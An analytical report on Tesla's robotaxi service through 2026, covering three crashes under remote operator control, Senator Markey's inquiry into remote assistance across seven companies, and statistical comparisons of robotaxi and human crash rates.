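A remote operator was driving in three of the crashes that Tesla's robotaxis had up to June 2026. Each time, the car had stopped and needed help, and it hit a stationary object at less than 10 mph while the operator was trying to get it moving. The worst result was a minor injury. Tesla has not published how many times its staff have driven cars remotely, so how often this leads to a crash can't be calculated.

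### Tesla's procedure

Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, wrote in the company's letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Markey that operators step in only in response to requests from the driving system or a rider. They first try milder options, such as advice, a new route or a "nudge", which moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. She wrote that they take direct control only "after all other available intervention actions have been exhausted".

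An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though in another answer Steakley wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill. The driving system has to grant access, and the operator then can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla's software also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting any command.

These limits meant that nobody in Tesla's offices could take over a car at 40 mph to prevent a crash. Remote driving was for recovering a car that had already stopped and could not replace a safety monitor.

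The operators were Tesla employees in Austin and Palo Alto, and the Palo Alto staff served as backup for the Austin service. Tesla required a clean driving record, at least three years with a US licence and a drug test. New operators trained in a classroom and behind the wheel, then practised on simulated cases until a team lead approved them. They were active for about seven and a half hours per shift and worked at most five days in a row. Tesla logged every remote action and audited some sessions each week.

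Citing trade secrets, Steakley did not answer questions about how often staff intervened, how long signals took, which past crashes involved remote staff and what Tesla's internal rules were. She named the two cities but did not give the number of operators in each, which Markey had asked for.

The omission of past crashes matters most, because by then Tesla had already had two under remote driving. The secrecy argument was also weak here, since Tesla had withdrawn its confidentiality claim for at least one crash narrative six days before the date of the letter. Markey's office published its findings on 31 March, about six weeks before the public could read any of the narratives, so it had no way of knowing about either crash.

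### Waymo and the five other companies

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the same questions to seven companies, and only Tesla replied that its staff could take over driving a car in service. The delays in the table come from the companies' letters and from follow-up answers in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They are one-way delays between the vehicle and the operator, in milliseconds (ms).

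| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

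Waymo's agents respond to requests from the driving software or suggest a path, and the software determines whether to follow the suggestion. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the software often resolves the problem before the agent replies. According to Waymo's letter, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines, but the team that handled collisions and other emergencies was entirely in the US.

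Waymo had also built a tool for a car that stops in the highway lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The Tesla that hit a tree stump in Houston was on a dead-end residential street, not a highway, although Electrek thought that the situation Waymo's tool was built for was "almost exactly the Houston scenario". Tesla's operators also had much more freedom, since they could steer the car and drive it at 10 mph, when it has 25 times as much kinetic energy as at 2 mph.

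The other companies ruled out remote driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave a security reason as well as a safety one. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says the trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither Aurora's staff nor an intruder can drive one remotely. Any channel that lets an employee steer a car is also a target for hackers. Tesla protected its channel with encryption and a physical security device that operators needed to log in, and the speed cap would presumably limit what an intruder could do if those failed.

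Advice from remote agents can also lead to dangerous driving. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey used this case to question the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice.

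Even so, a company whose remote staff only advise has two chances to catch a mistake, because the software keeps monitoring the road after they answer. Steakley did not list an automatic obstacle check among the limits on Tesla's remote drivers, and if there was one, it did not prevent the three crashes.

### The three crashes

The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025, within about five weeks of the launch. A Model Y had stopped on the right side of a street and would not continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* quotes Tesla's account, in which the operator took control, "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned towards the left side of the street. The car went up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. One person was slightly hurt, probably the monitor, since there were no passengers.

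In January 2026, also in Austin, a car was driving straight along a street when the monitor asked for help with navigation. The car stopped and an operator took over. The operator continued straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left fender and tyre. Nobody was hurt, and Engadget reported that this car had no passengers either.

In both cases the monitor made the request, although Steakley later mentioned requests only from the driving system and riders. The monitors probably asked someone in an office to drive because they were in the passenger seat, as was normal in Austin, and could not reach the pedals. This is another reason to doubt Engadget's report that the monitors were behind the wheel, since a monitor in the driver's seat could have driven the car.

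The narratives include no milder step before the takeover. The operators may have tried one that Tesla left out of these very short accounts, or the rule that remote driving is a last resort may be newer than the crashes.

The third crash was in Houston in May 2026, within six weeks of Tesla's opening there. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope while receiving remote support. The operator "continued to recover the vehicle", as Tesla put it, and the car hit a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. The damage was minor and the car did not need a tow.

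It is unclear whether the software or the remote operator steered the car onto the slope. Tesla wrote that the driving system "was being supported remotely" then, which could mean the software was still driving on an operator's advice. If so, the software was partly at fault for getting the car into the grass. The operator was evidently driving by the time the car reached the stump, because Tesla gave the type of driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Electrek noted that none of Tesla's earlier robotaxi reports had used that code.

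| Crash | Speed | Safety monitor | Passengers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | Yes | None | Minor injury |
| Barricade, Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | Yes | None | Scraped fender and tyre |
| Tree stump, Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | No, by Tesla's account of its Houston cars | Not mentioned in Electrek's account | Minor damage |

Tesla may have used the new code simply because the driver's seat was empty. In Austin, it could enter an employee in the car as the operator, but in Houston it probably had only the person in the office to enter.

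### Why remote driving is hard

Video from the car takes time to reach the operator, and the operator's commands take time to get back. At 10 mph, a car travels about 2.2 metres during a half-second delay, or about half the length of a Model Y. Half a second is the worst case that May Mobility reported, and Tesla gave no figure. The delay did not put May Mobility's cars at the same risk, because its staff can't drive them remotely.

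The table compares the stopping distances of a driver in the car and a remote driver whose video and commands add a total of half a second of delay. The distances are based on a one-second reaction time for both drivers and braking at half the acceleration of gravity, which is firm but not an emergency stop.

| Speed | Travelled in half a second | Stopping distance, driver in the car | Stopping distance, remote driver |
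|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 6.5 m | 8.7 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 31.8 m | 38.5 m |

Tesla's speed cap therefore makes sense. At 10 mph the car travels a couple of metres during the delay, which is tolerable on an open street but not next to a fence. If the delay were half a second in each direction, the car would travel 4.5 metres during the round trip.

Delay also makes steering harder. The operator sees the car where it was a moment ago, turns the wheel, sees no effect yet and may turn it further. By the time the video shows the first turn, the car has turned too much. Operators can avoid this by turning the wheel a little and waiting to see the effect, which is easier at walking pace.

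The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Motional's two figures for delay add up to a 380 ms round trip, and Waymo's round trip from its American centres would take 300 ms if the delay is the same both ways. Waymo gave sensitivity to delay as its reason for never using remote driving. The Senate report found no research or federal standard that set a limit on delay for remote assistance, where a late answer usually just keeps the car stopped for longer.

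Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the roughly 2,400 km between Palo Alto and Austin add only about 12 ms of delay each way. Compressing the video and sending it over a mobile network normally take much longer. Distance matters more between continents. The roughly 12,000 km from the Philippines to the western US account for about 60 of the extra 100 ms that Waymo reported for its overseas agents.

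A remote driver also sees less than a driver in the car, who can lean forward or get out and look. Cameras show the surroundings on a flat screen, which makes distances harder to judge, and the picture gets worse if the connection does. The operator joins without having watched the car get into the situation.

The remote driver can't feel the car either. Someone in the driver's seat notices at once when a wheel touches a kerb or the car starts to tilt, but a remote driver sees only a small movement of the picture on a screen.

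These difficulties may explain some of the crashes better than others. The scraped left corner in the barricade crash looks like the result of a misjudged gap, which is mainly a visibility problem. Hitting the stump also looks like a visibility problem, though a driver in the car might have missed it in the grass too. Delay probably had little to do with the Houston crash, since a car moving at 2 mph travels less than half a metre in half a second.

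In the fence crash, the operator's inability to feel the car's movement may have mattered more. A driver on board would have felt the kerb and probably braked. At 8 mph, with a one-second reaction time and a half-second delay, the car would have travelled another 5.4 metres before a remote operator's braking took effect. This is only a possible explanation, because Tesla did not give the distance between the kerb and the fence, and it does not explain why the operator steered towards the kerb.

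### What three crashes can show

Electrek saw a pattern in which the software gets stuck, a human takes over and the human crashes the car. It added that all the remote interventions in the crash reports had led to collisions, which is necessarily true because only a collision produces a crash report. Nobody has to file one when an operator drives a car out of a dead end without hitting anything.

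Calculating a failure rate requires the number of remote drives as well as the number of crashes. What Tesla has published is consistent with its operators having driven cars remotely 30 times by the end of May, which would mean one drive in ten ended in a collision, or 3,000 times, which would mean one in a thousand. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so there is no industry figure to use instead.

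The count of three may also be too low because of the 30-second rule in NHTSA's reporting order. A car at 10 mph travels about 134 metres in 30 seconds, so most recoveries should fall within the limit, but a car in a slow and complicated recovery could crash after the limit has passed.

Remote driving was almost certainly much worse per mile than the software. Up to June, Tesla's cars hit stationary objects six times with the software driving and three times under remote driving. If operators drove 1% of the distance, which is surely too high because Tesla described remote driving as rare, their rate of such collisions would be about 50 times the software's. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 230, and it would be higher if operators drove a smaller share of the distance.

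But this comparison is unfair to the operators. They take over where the software has already failed, such as on blocked streets and in dead ends, while the software drives the easy miles in between. A fairer comparison would be with a person who gets into the same stuck car and drives it out, but nobody has published data on that.

If Tesla's limits already applied at the time, the crashes show that they were not enough to prevent collisions with things as large as a fence and a construction barricade. Both cars were going slower than 10 mph, so the cap would have made no difference. Electrek was right to find the crashes worrying as Tesla prepared to remove its monitors, since having an employee in the car did not prevent either of them. But Electrek went too far when it later called the Houston crash a story about "how often these cars need a human to bail them out", because one crash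 is not evidence of how often that happened.

### The case for remote driving

A robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Other drivers may hit it or swerve around it, and it can delay an ambulance. If remote staff can only give advice and the software can't use it, the car stays there until someone arrives. Motional, for example, may send field staff in such cases. Steakley argued that remote driving moves the car promptly, without waiting for emergency crews or a Tesla employee.

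The argument is good for a busy road, where clearing the way twenty minutes sooner is worth a scraped fender, and even Waymo built a tool for the most dangerous version of the problem. It applies less well to the three crashes. The first car had stopped at the side of a street and the third in a dead end, where waiting for a crew would probably have been annoying but safe. The benefit also depends on how long a crew takes to arrive, and Tesla gave no figures for that.

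In a February 2026 filing to California's regulators, Tesla argued that its combination of drivers in the car and remote operators in the US was more reliable than Waymo's driverless service, according to a passage reproduced by DSHR's Blog (2026). Tesla cited the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 as evidence. But Tesla's cars there had drivers, who can get through a junction with dead traffic lights whatever the software does, so the blackout is an argument for having someone in the car. Remote driving might well do badly in a power cut, because it needs a working mobile network.

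Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and might be an important backup. He complained that nobody outside the companies could check how they worked.

### Federal action after Markey's request

In that letter, dated 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the same day that he was working on a bill to set standards for where operators work, how long signals may take and what qualifications staff need. It would also make companies report on their remote operations.

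Such reports could supply the missing number of remote drives, which NHTSA's crash data can't show because they leave out successful interventions. Senator Edward J. Markey's office later asked NHTSA whether Tesla might miss crashes when a car has no connection or the crash damages its communication system. The question was about Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving, but a lost connection is also a danger in remote driving. Tesla wrote that its software checks the connection before accepting commands. It did not describe what the car does if the signal drops while an operator is driving.

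### Stuck Cybercabs

Remote driving became more important to Tesla in September 2026, when it began paid rides in the Cybercab. If a Model Y gets stuck, an employee can go to it and drive it away. That isn't possible with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders on 3 December that staff connect to a stuck Cybercab and drive it like a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. He added that it would be dangerous to let everyone on the internet do this. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) also describes remote driving as Tesla's current way of freeing the cars.

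In March, Steakley had presented remote driving as a rare last resort that spared field staff a trip. It may be the only quick way to free a Cybercab when the software can't. Tesla also had far more cars to look after. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) gave Tesla's figure of more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas. If each one needed a remote drive once a month, operators would do more than 30 a day. If one drive in a thousand ended in a collision, there would be about one collision a month. At one in ten, there would be about three a day.

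Staff do not always drive a stuck car away while the customer waits. In November, Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* reported that Clarkson, a British broadcaster, ordered a Cybercab in Texas that stopped around the corner from his pickup point and stayed there. A Tesla representative told him to cancel and request another.

Musk also said at the meeting that he knew of "zero injuries". At the time, Tesla put its fleet's total at more than 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla's crash reports include two minor injuries, one in the fence crash. Musk may have meant only Cybercabs, or only cars without a monitor, but the statement is wrong for the service as a whole.

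The same problem was delaying sales to private buyers. Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs in December, and an owner would need a way to free a stuck car without an operator's tools. In *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, Levin quoted Musk as saying that the software for this was unfinished and "should be landing in like a week or two".

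## Whether the crash rate can be compared with human drivers

In February 2026 several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. The figures behind that claim include different kinds of crash for the robotaxis and for people, so they can't show whether the robotaxis drove worse than people or whether they were safe. By May 2026 the driverless cars had covered too few miles for anyone outside Tesla to judge their safety.

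### One crash per 57,000 miles

Electrek estimated the miles driven per crash by dividing 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) and *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) repeated the estimate.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 14 crashes | Tesla's reports to NHTSA for July 2025 to January 2026 |
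| 700,000 miles to November | A chart of paid miles in Tesla's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| 800,000 miles to mid-January | Electrek's extrapolation from that chart |
| One minor crash per 229,000 miles | Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report, for the average US driver, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla robotaxis reportedly crashing at a rate thats 4x higher than humans* |

Luck alone can't explain the gap. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. For 14 crashes, it gives a 95% range of about 8 to 23 for the true average, or one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles. Even 105,000 miles is less than half of 229,000.

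The mileage is a bigger problem. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* earlier put the total at about 500,000 miles by November, apparently from the same chart. The chart probably also included the Bay Area, where people drove the cars. Electrek reported in October 2025 that the Austin service had covered 250,000 miles since June. To reach 700,000 miles by the end of November, each of the 32 cars that volunteers had found in Austin would have had to drive more than 350 miles a day, which takes nearly 24 hours at 15 mph.

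If the Austin cars instead kept up their average pace from before October, they had driven about 430,000 paid miles by mid-January, and the rate was one crash per 31,000 miles. Paid miles leave out the driving between customers, when many of the crashes happened, and including it would lower the crash rate. The crash count was also slightly low, since later data include a fifteenth crash by the end of January, in which a car hit the construction barricade.

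### Why the two rates don't match

Gioino also used a second figure for human drivers, one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis look eight times worse than people. It treats a collision between two cars as one crash, as national statistics do, while the robotaxi figure is a count of the cars involved. Waymo explains this error on its safety page and says the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving.

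Around half of crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). City streets also have more crashes per mile than the national mix of roads, which includes freeways. The table adjusts for these two factors in turn.

| Human crashes counted | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
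| Police-reported crashes, whole US | 540,000 |
| Police-reported crashes per vehicle, whole US | 304,000 |
| Police-reported crashes per vehicle, four cities without freeways | 246,000 |
| The same, doubled to include unreported crashes | 123,000 |

The corrections reduce the gap from about nine times to about two. The remaining gap could come from contacts too slight for anyone to call a crash, such as a robotaxi touching a kerb at 2 mph.

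Safety monitors, by contrast, make the software look safer than it is, because they prevented an unknown number of crashes. The corrections above therefore don't show that the software drives safely.

The same crude division gives a misleading result for Waymo. Electrek divided 125 million driverless miles by 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash per 98,600 miles. Compared with Tesla's figure for human drivers, that would make Waymo more than twice as dangerous as a person, but every careful study described below found it much safer. Waymo's figure also lies inside the 95% range for Tesla's Robotaxi figure, so the division doesn't establish a difference between the two companies either.

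### Counting only the crashes Tesla caused

In seven of the crashes up to January, a Tesla driven by its software or a remote driver hit something stationary. That is one such crash per 114,000 miles across a total of 800,000 miles, with a 95% range of 55,000 to 285,000. Including the crashes involving the dog and the burst tyre, which are harder to classify, would make it one per 89,000 miles.

The twofold difference between Tesla's rate of one crash per 114,000 miles and the human rate of one per 229,000 understates the gap, because human crash rates normally include drivers who were rear-ended at a red light, and this calculation has removed those crashes for Tesla only. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If one driver caused each crash, about 56% of the drivers involved were at fault, so a human rate of one crash per 229,000 miles in any role would be one at-fault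 crash per 410,000 miles. Tesla's rate would then be 3.6 times the human rate, close to the original ratio of four.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places, for crashes of similar severity. It counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. It calculates the human rate from police records in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights that rate by where in each city its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

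Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported Waymo's newest results in September, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, and 82% fewer with any injury.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
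| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so comparing against a single national average can make the same car seem safer than human drivers in one city and less safe in another.

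Waymo's researchers published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists its main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

### Criticisms of Waymo's results

Waymo evaluated its own cars, which is an obvious objection to its results. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the narratives of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. By that standard, only 22% of the crashes would or might have been reported.

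That left 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. But the Austin figure came from about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate for the four cities, drivers would have two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there. Tesla's Austin mileage in the February estimate was about the same as Waymo's in the IIHS study.

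If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were also serious enough to report, that would be about three, or one per 260,000 miles, close to the human rate of one per 246,000. This estimate is too uncertain to show that the rates were equal. With only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 90,000 miles to one per 1.3 million. The 22% also comes from years when companies had to report even slighter contacts, so Tesla's share was probably higher.

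Many robotaxis are empty, which makes the comparison with human drivers misleading in a subtler way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes but only 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when a passenger was on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. An empty car does leave one fewer person to be hurt in a crash, but that doesn't make the software a better driver.

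Two rough calculations suggest how much these choices matter. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's 82% reduction falls to about 74%. If Jang's figures for occupied cars applied to Waymo's whole fleet, injury crashes would rise by about half. The two changes together would still leave a reduction of about 59%.

The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addressed the problem of old cars by using newer cars with modern driver assistance as one of its benchmarks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for these newer cars, reductions only slightly smaller than those against all drivers. Waymo concedes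 that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers or human taxi drivers, and that its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day.

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote in January 2026, as Grzelewski reported, that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He is right about equivalent trips, because the data on human drivers don't track individual trips. But the evidence on Waymo's overall crash rate on city streets is now much stronger than his remark suggests.

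### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla began giving a separate total for its driverless cars in July 2026. On 22 July its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). According to Smart Cities Dive, he added, "Any reports have been of other [vehicles] impacting us when we were stationary."

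That was wrong, because in May two cars that Tesla said were driverless had hit objects, one a chain in Dallas and the other a tree stump in Houston. He could fairly call both incidents minor, though.

Driverless miles were a small part of the total. EVwire reported about 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, a figure that seems to include the Bay Area.

The driverless total had passed one million miles by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By the end of that month it was close to 2 million miles (3.2 million km), about eight times the total at the end of June, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results.

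The newest crash count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter that is very critical of Tesla but uses NHTSA's data. It lists 24 driverless crashes from May to September and 19 crashes with a monitor on board since July 2025.

| Period | Driverless miles, roughly | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of June | 250,000 | 6 | 42,000 |
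| July and August | 750,000 | 12 | 63,000 |
| September | 1 million | 6 | 170,000 |
| Total | 2 million | 24 | 83,000 |

The driverless cars had 18 crashes in their first million miles and six in their second. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance if the crash rate had stayed the same, though late reports could still raise the September count. Motorhead, by contrast, wrote that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles.

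The 95% range for the overall rate is one crash per 56,000 to 130,000 miles, which overlaps with the range for the monitored cars. The overall rate has the same flaw as the February estimate, because it includes every reportable crash, however minor.

Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison with human drivers. Of the 24 crashes, Motorhead mentions one that caused an injury requiring hospital treatment, so Musk's claim of "zero injuries" was probably wrong even for cars without monitors. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have 6.5 injury crashes in 2 million miles, and the chance of one or none would be about 1%.

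This is encouraging for Tesla, but that benchmark describes the parts of Austin where Waymo drives. Tesla's miles were spread over six metropolitan areas, and Tesla has not broken them down by city. If the right human rate were half the benchmark, the chance of one injury crash or none would be 16%, which is too high to rule out luck.

### How many miles it would take

The distance needed depends on how common the crashes are and how different the cars are from people. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average, which leads to a simple approximation:

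M = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [4B × (1 − √R)²]

M is the distance in millions of miles, B is the number of human crashes per million miles, and R is the robotaxi's true crash rate divided by the human rate. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table uses Waymo's Austin benchmarks of 3.25 injury crashes and 0.17 serious ones per million miles.

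| Robotaxi's true rate | Miles needed, any injury | Miles needed, serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 84% lower than people's | 1.7 million | 32 million |
| Half of people's | 7 million | 130 million |
| 20% lower than people's | 54 million | 1 billion |
| Twice people's | 3.5 million | 67 million |

Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 250,000 miles by the end of June 2026. Human drivers would average 0.8 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 44% of the time. Either zero injury crashes or one in the record in May would therefore have been weak evidence of how the cars compared with human drivers.

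By December Tesla had reported a total of more than 10 million autonomous miles. If most of those were driverless, they are enough to detect an injury rate half that of human drivers, once the crash reports for the same months are public. They are far too few to determine how the rate of serious injuries compares.

### The senators' questions about customers' cars

A separate dispute concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in customers' own Teslas. Tesla's executives have called a car using it "10x safer" than one driven by a person. That claim describes a human driver and the software working together, so it can't be applied to a robotaxi with no driver on board.

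Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged Tesla's figures in a letter to NHTSA of 16 June 2026, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). They drew on a Reuters investigation and made three main criticisms of the method:

- Tesla counted a crash only if the software was active within five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.
- It compared its own airbag crashes with human crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category.
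- It compared fairly new Teslas with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

The shorter limit misses more of the crashes that follow a driver's takeover, but the 30-second limit also includes crashes unrelated to the software, and the letter gives no estimate of how many crashes the difference affects. The airbag comparison is harder to defend because it makes human drivers look worse by counting milder crashes for them. The senators pointed out that federal data on airbag crashes were available.

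They asked whether NHTSA had checked Tesla's claims, obtained the data behind them or evaluated the five-second limit, and requested answers by 6 July. They also urged the agency to make companies report their mileage and fleet size, which its crash reporting order does not require. In May, NHTSA had described the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies' safety. A month later, IIHS also found that mileage was missing and that it could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo.

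## Why the fleet stayed small: Tesla's account and its critics

The most likely reason Tesla had only a few dozen driverless cars in May 2026 is that its driving software was not reliable enough for more. Elon Musk came close to saying this when he told investors that Tesla still had to prove the cars were safe and that they got stuck too often. Regulators, a shortage of vehicles and a lack of depots explain much less.

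### The earnings call of 22 April

On the call reproduced in *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026), Musk named two different limits on expansion. In his opening remarks he said that the limiting factor was "rigorous validation". Near the end he said that much of what held back wider deployment was "actually not safety issues but convenience issues". The car "gets paranoid and gets stuck", he said, because Tesla had programmed it for maximum safety.

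Some cars would not cross railway lines, and others waited at red lights that never changed. Where construction blocked a turn, a car might circle the block endlessly, trying the same turn each time. Musk also described "a dozen or more" robotaxis lined up in an Austin turning lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. He may have been exaggerating, since Tesla had only about 50 cars in the city that spring and a dozen would have been about a quarter of them.

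Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described how the company decides whether to expand. It runs a test fleet across the United States, and when a person intervenes, engineers simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Tesla also collects data from customers' cars, which had driven almost 10 billion miles with driver assistance. The robotaxis alone would have supplied data too slowly, since forty cars driving 100 miles a day would need nearly five years to cover the 7 million miles it takes to show an injury rate half that of human drivers.

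The weakness of this method is that its answer depends on how realistic the simulation is. Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked where Tesla stood on measures such as miles per intervention or per accident. Elluswamy replied that Tesla tracked them all, but he gave no figures.

A shareholder had asked why Tesla didn't deploy thousands of cars so that it could remove safety monitors sooner. Elluswamy answered that the test fleet was growing, and that Tesla also had to stop robotaxis from blocking junctions and dropping people off in the wrong place. Those problems are a good reason not to run thousands of driverless cars, but a weaker reason not to run more cars with monitors. The number of monitored cars that volunteers saw in Texas fell that spring. The cost of paying an employee to sit in every car may be part of the reason.

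Elluswamy also claimed "zero incidents", which was true only of the driverless cars. Tesla had reported 17 crashes with monitors on board. Musk made a similar claim, but transcripts differ on his wording. In Alvarez's transcript, Musk said Tesla had not had a single "accident or injury" with the expansion, while Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) has "accidental injury", the wording Electrek also used.

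### Waiting for version 15

The Texas cars ran variants of version 14.3 of Tesla's driving software. Musk said this version was good enough for driverless operation, but that it "wouldn't be right" to deploy it at very large scale when Tesla knew of improvements that would make it safer. Those improvements were coming in version 15, a complete overhaul that he hoped to release by the end of 2026, or early 2027 at the latest.

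On the same call Musk said that version 14 was already significantly safer than a human driver. If so, people would be riding with worse drivers while Tesla waited. Tesla still had a commercial reason to wait, because it would be blamed for its cars' crashes but get no credit for the crashes they avoided. The same argument could also justify waiting indefinitely, since a better version is nearly always on the way.

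By July, according to Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026), the robotaxis were running an early form of version 15 that included about 40% of the planned improvements. Tesla's management said at the time that reliability was essentially the only limit on growth.

### Stuck cars and unsafe cars

Musk's distinction between safety and convenience is not clear-cut. The car's software has to classify a doubtful situation, such as an object near the tracks, as dangerous enough to stop for or not. If Tesla makes the car stop more readily, it will miss fewer dangers but get stuck more often.

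To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the software gives each situation a danger score and stops the car when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmless situations score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Software | Threshold | Stops for a harmless situation | Fails to stop for a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
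| Original, set to be more careful | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Improved, so dangers score 4 on average | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

The careful setting makes the car much safer, but it also makes the car stop in almost a third of harmless situations. Only better software can reduce either missed hazards or needless stops without increasing the other. A car that is safe only because it stops so often therefore has a software problem, even if its crash record is clean.

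Electrek argues that Tesla kept the fleet small because more cars would mean more crashes. At its estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, 40 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have a reportable crash about every two weeks, while 1,000 cars would have nearly two a day. Electrek also blames safety limits for the small service areas, long waits and slow routes.

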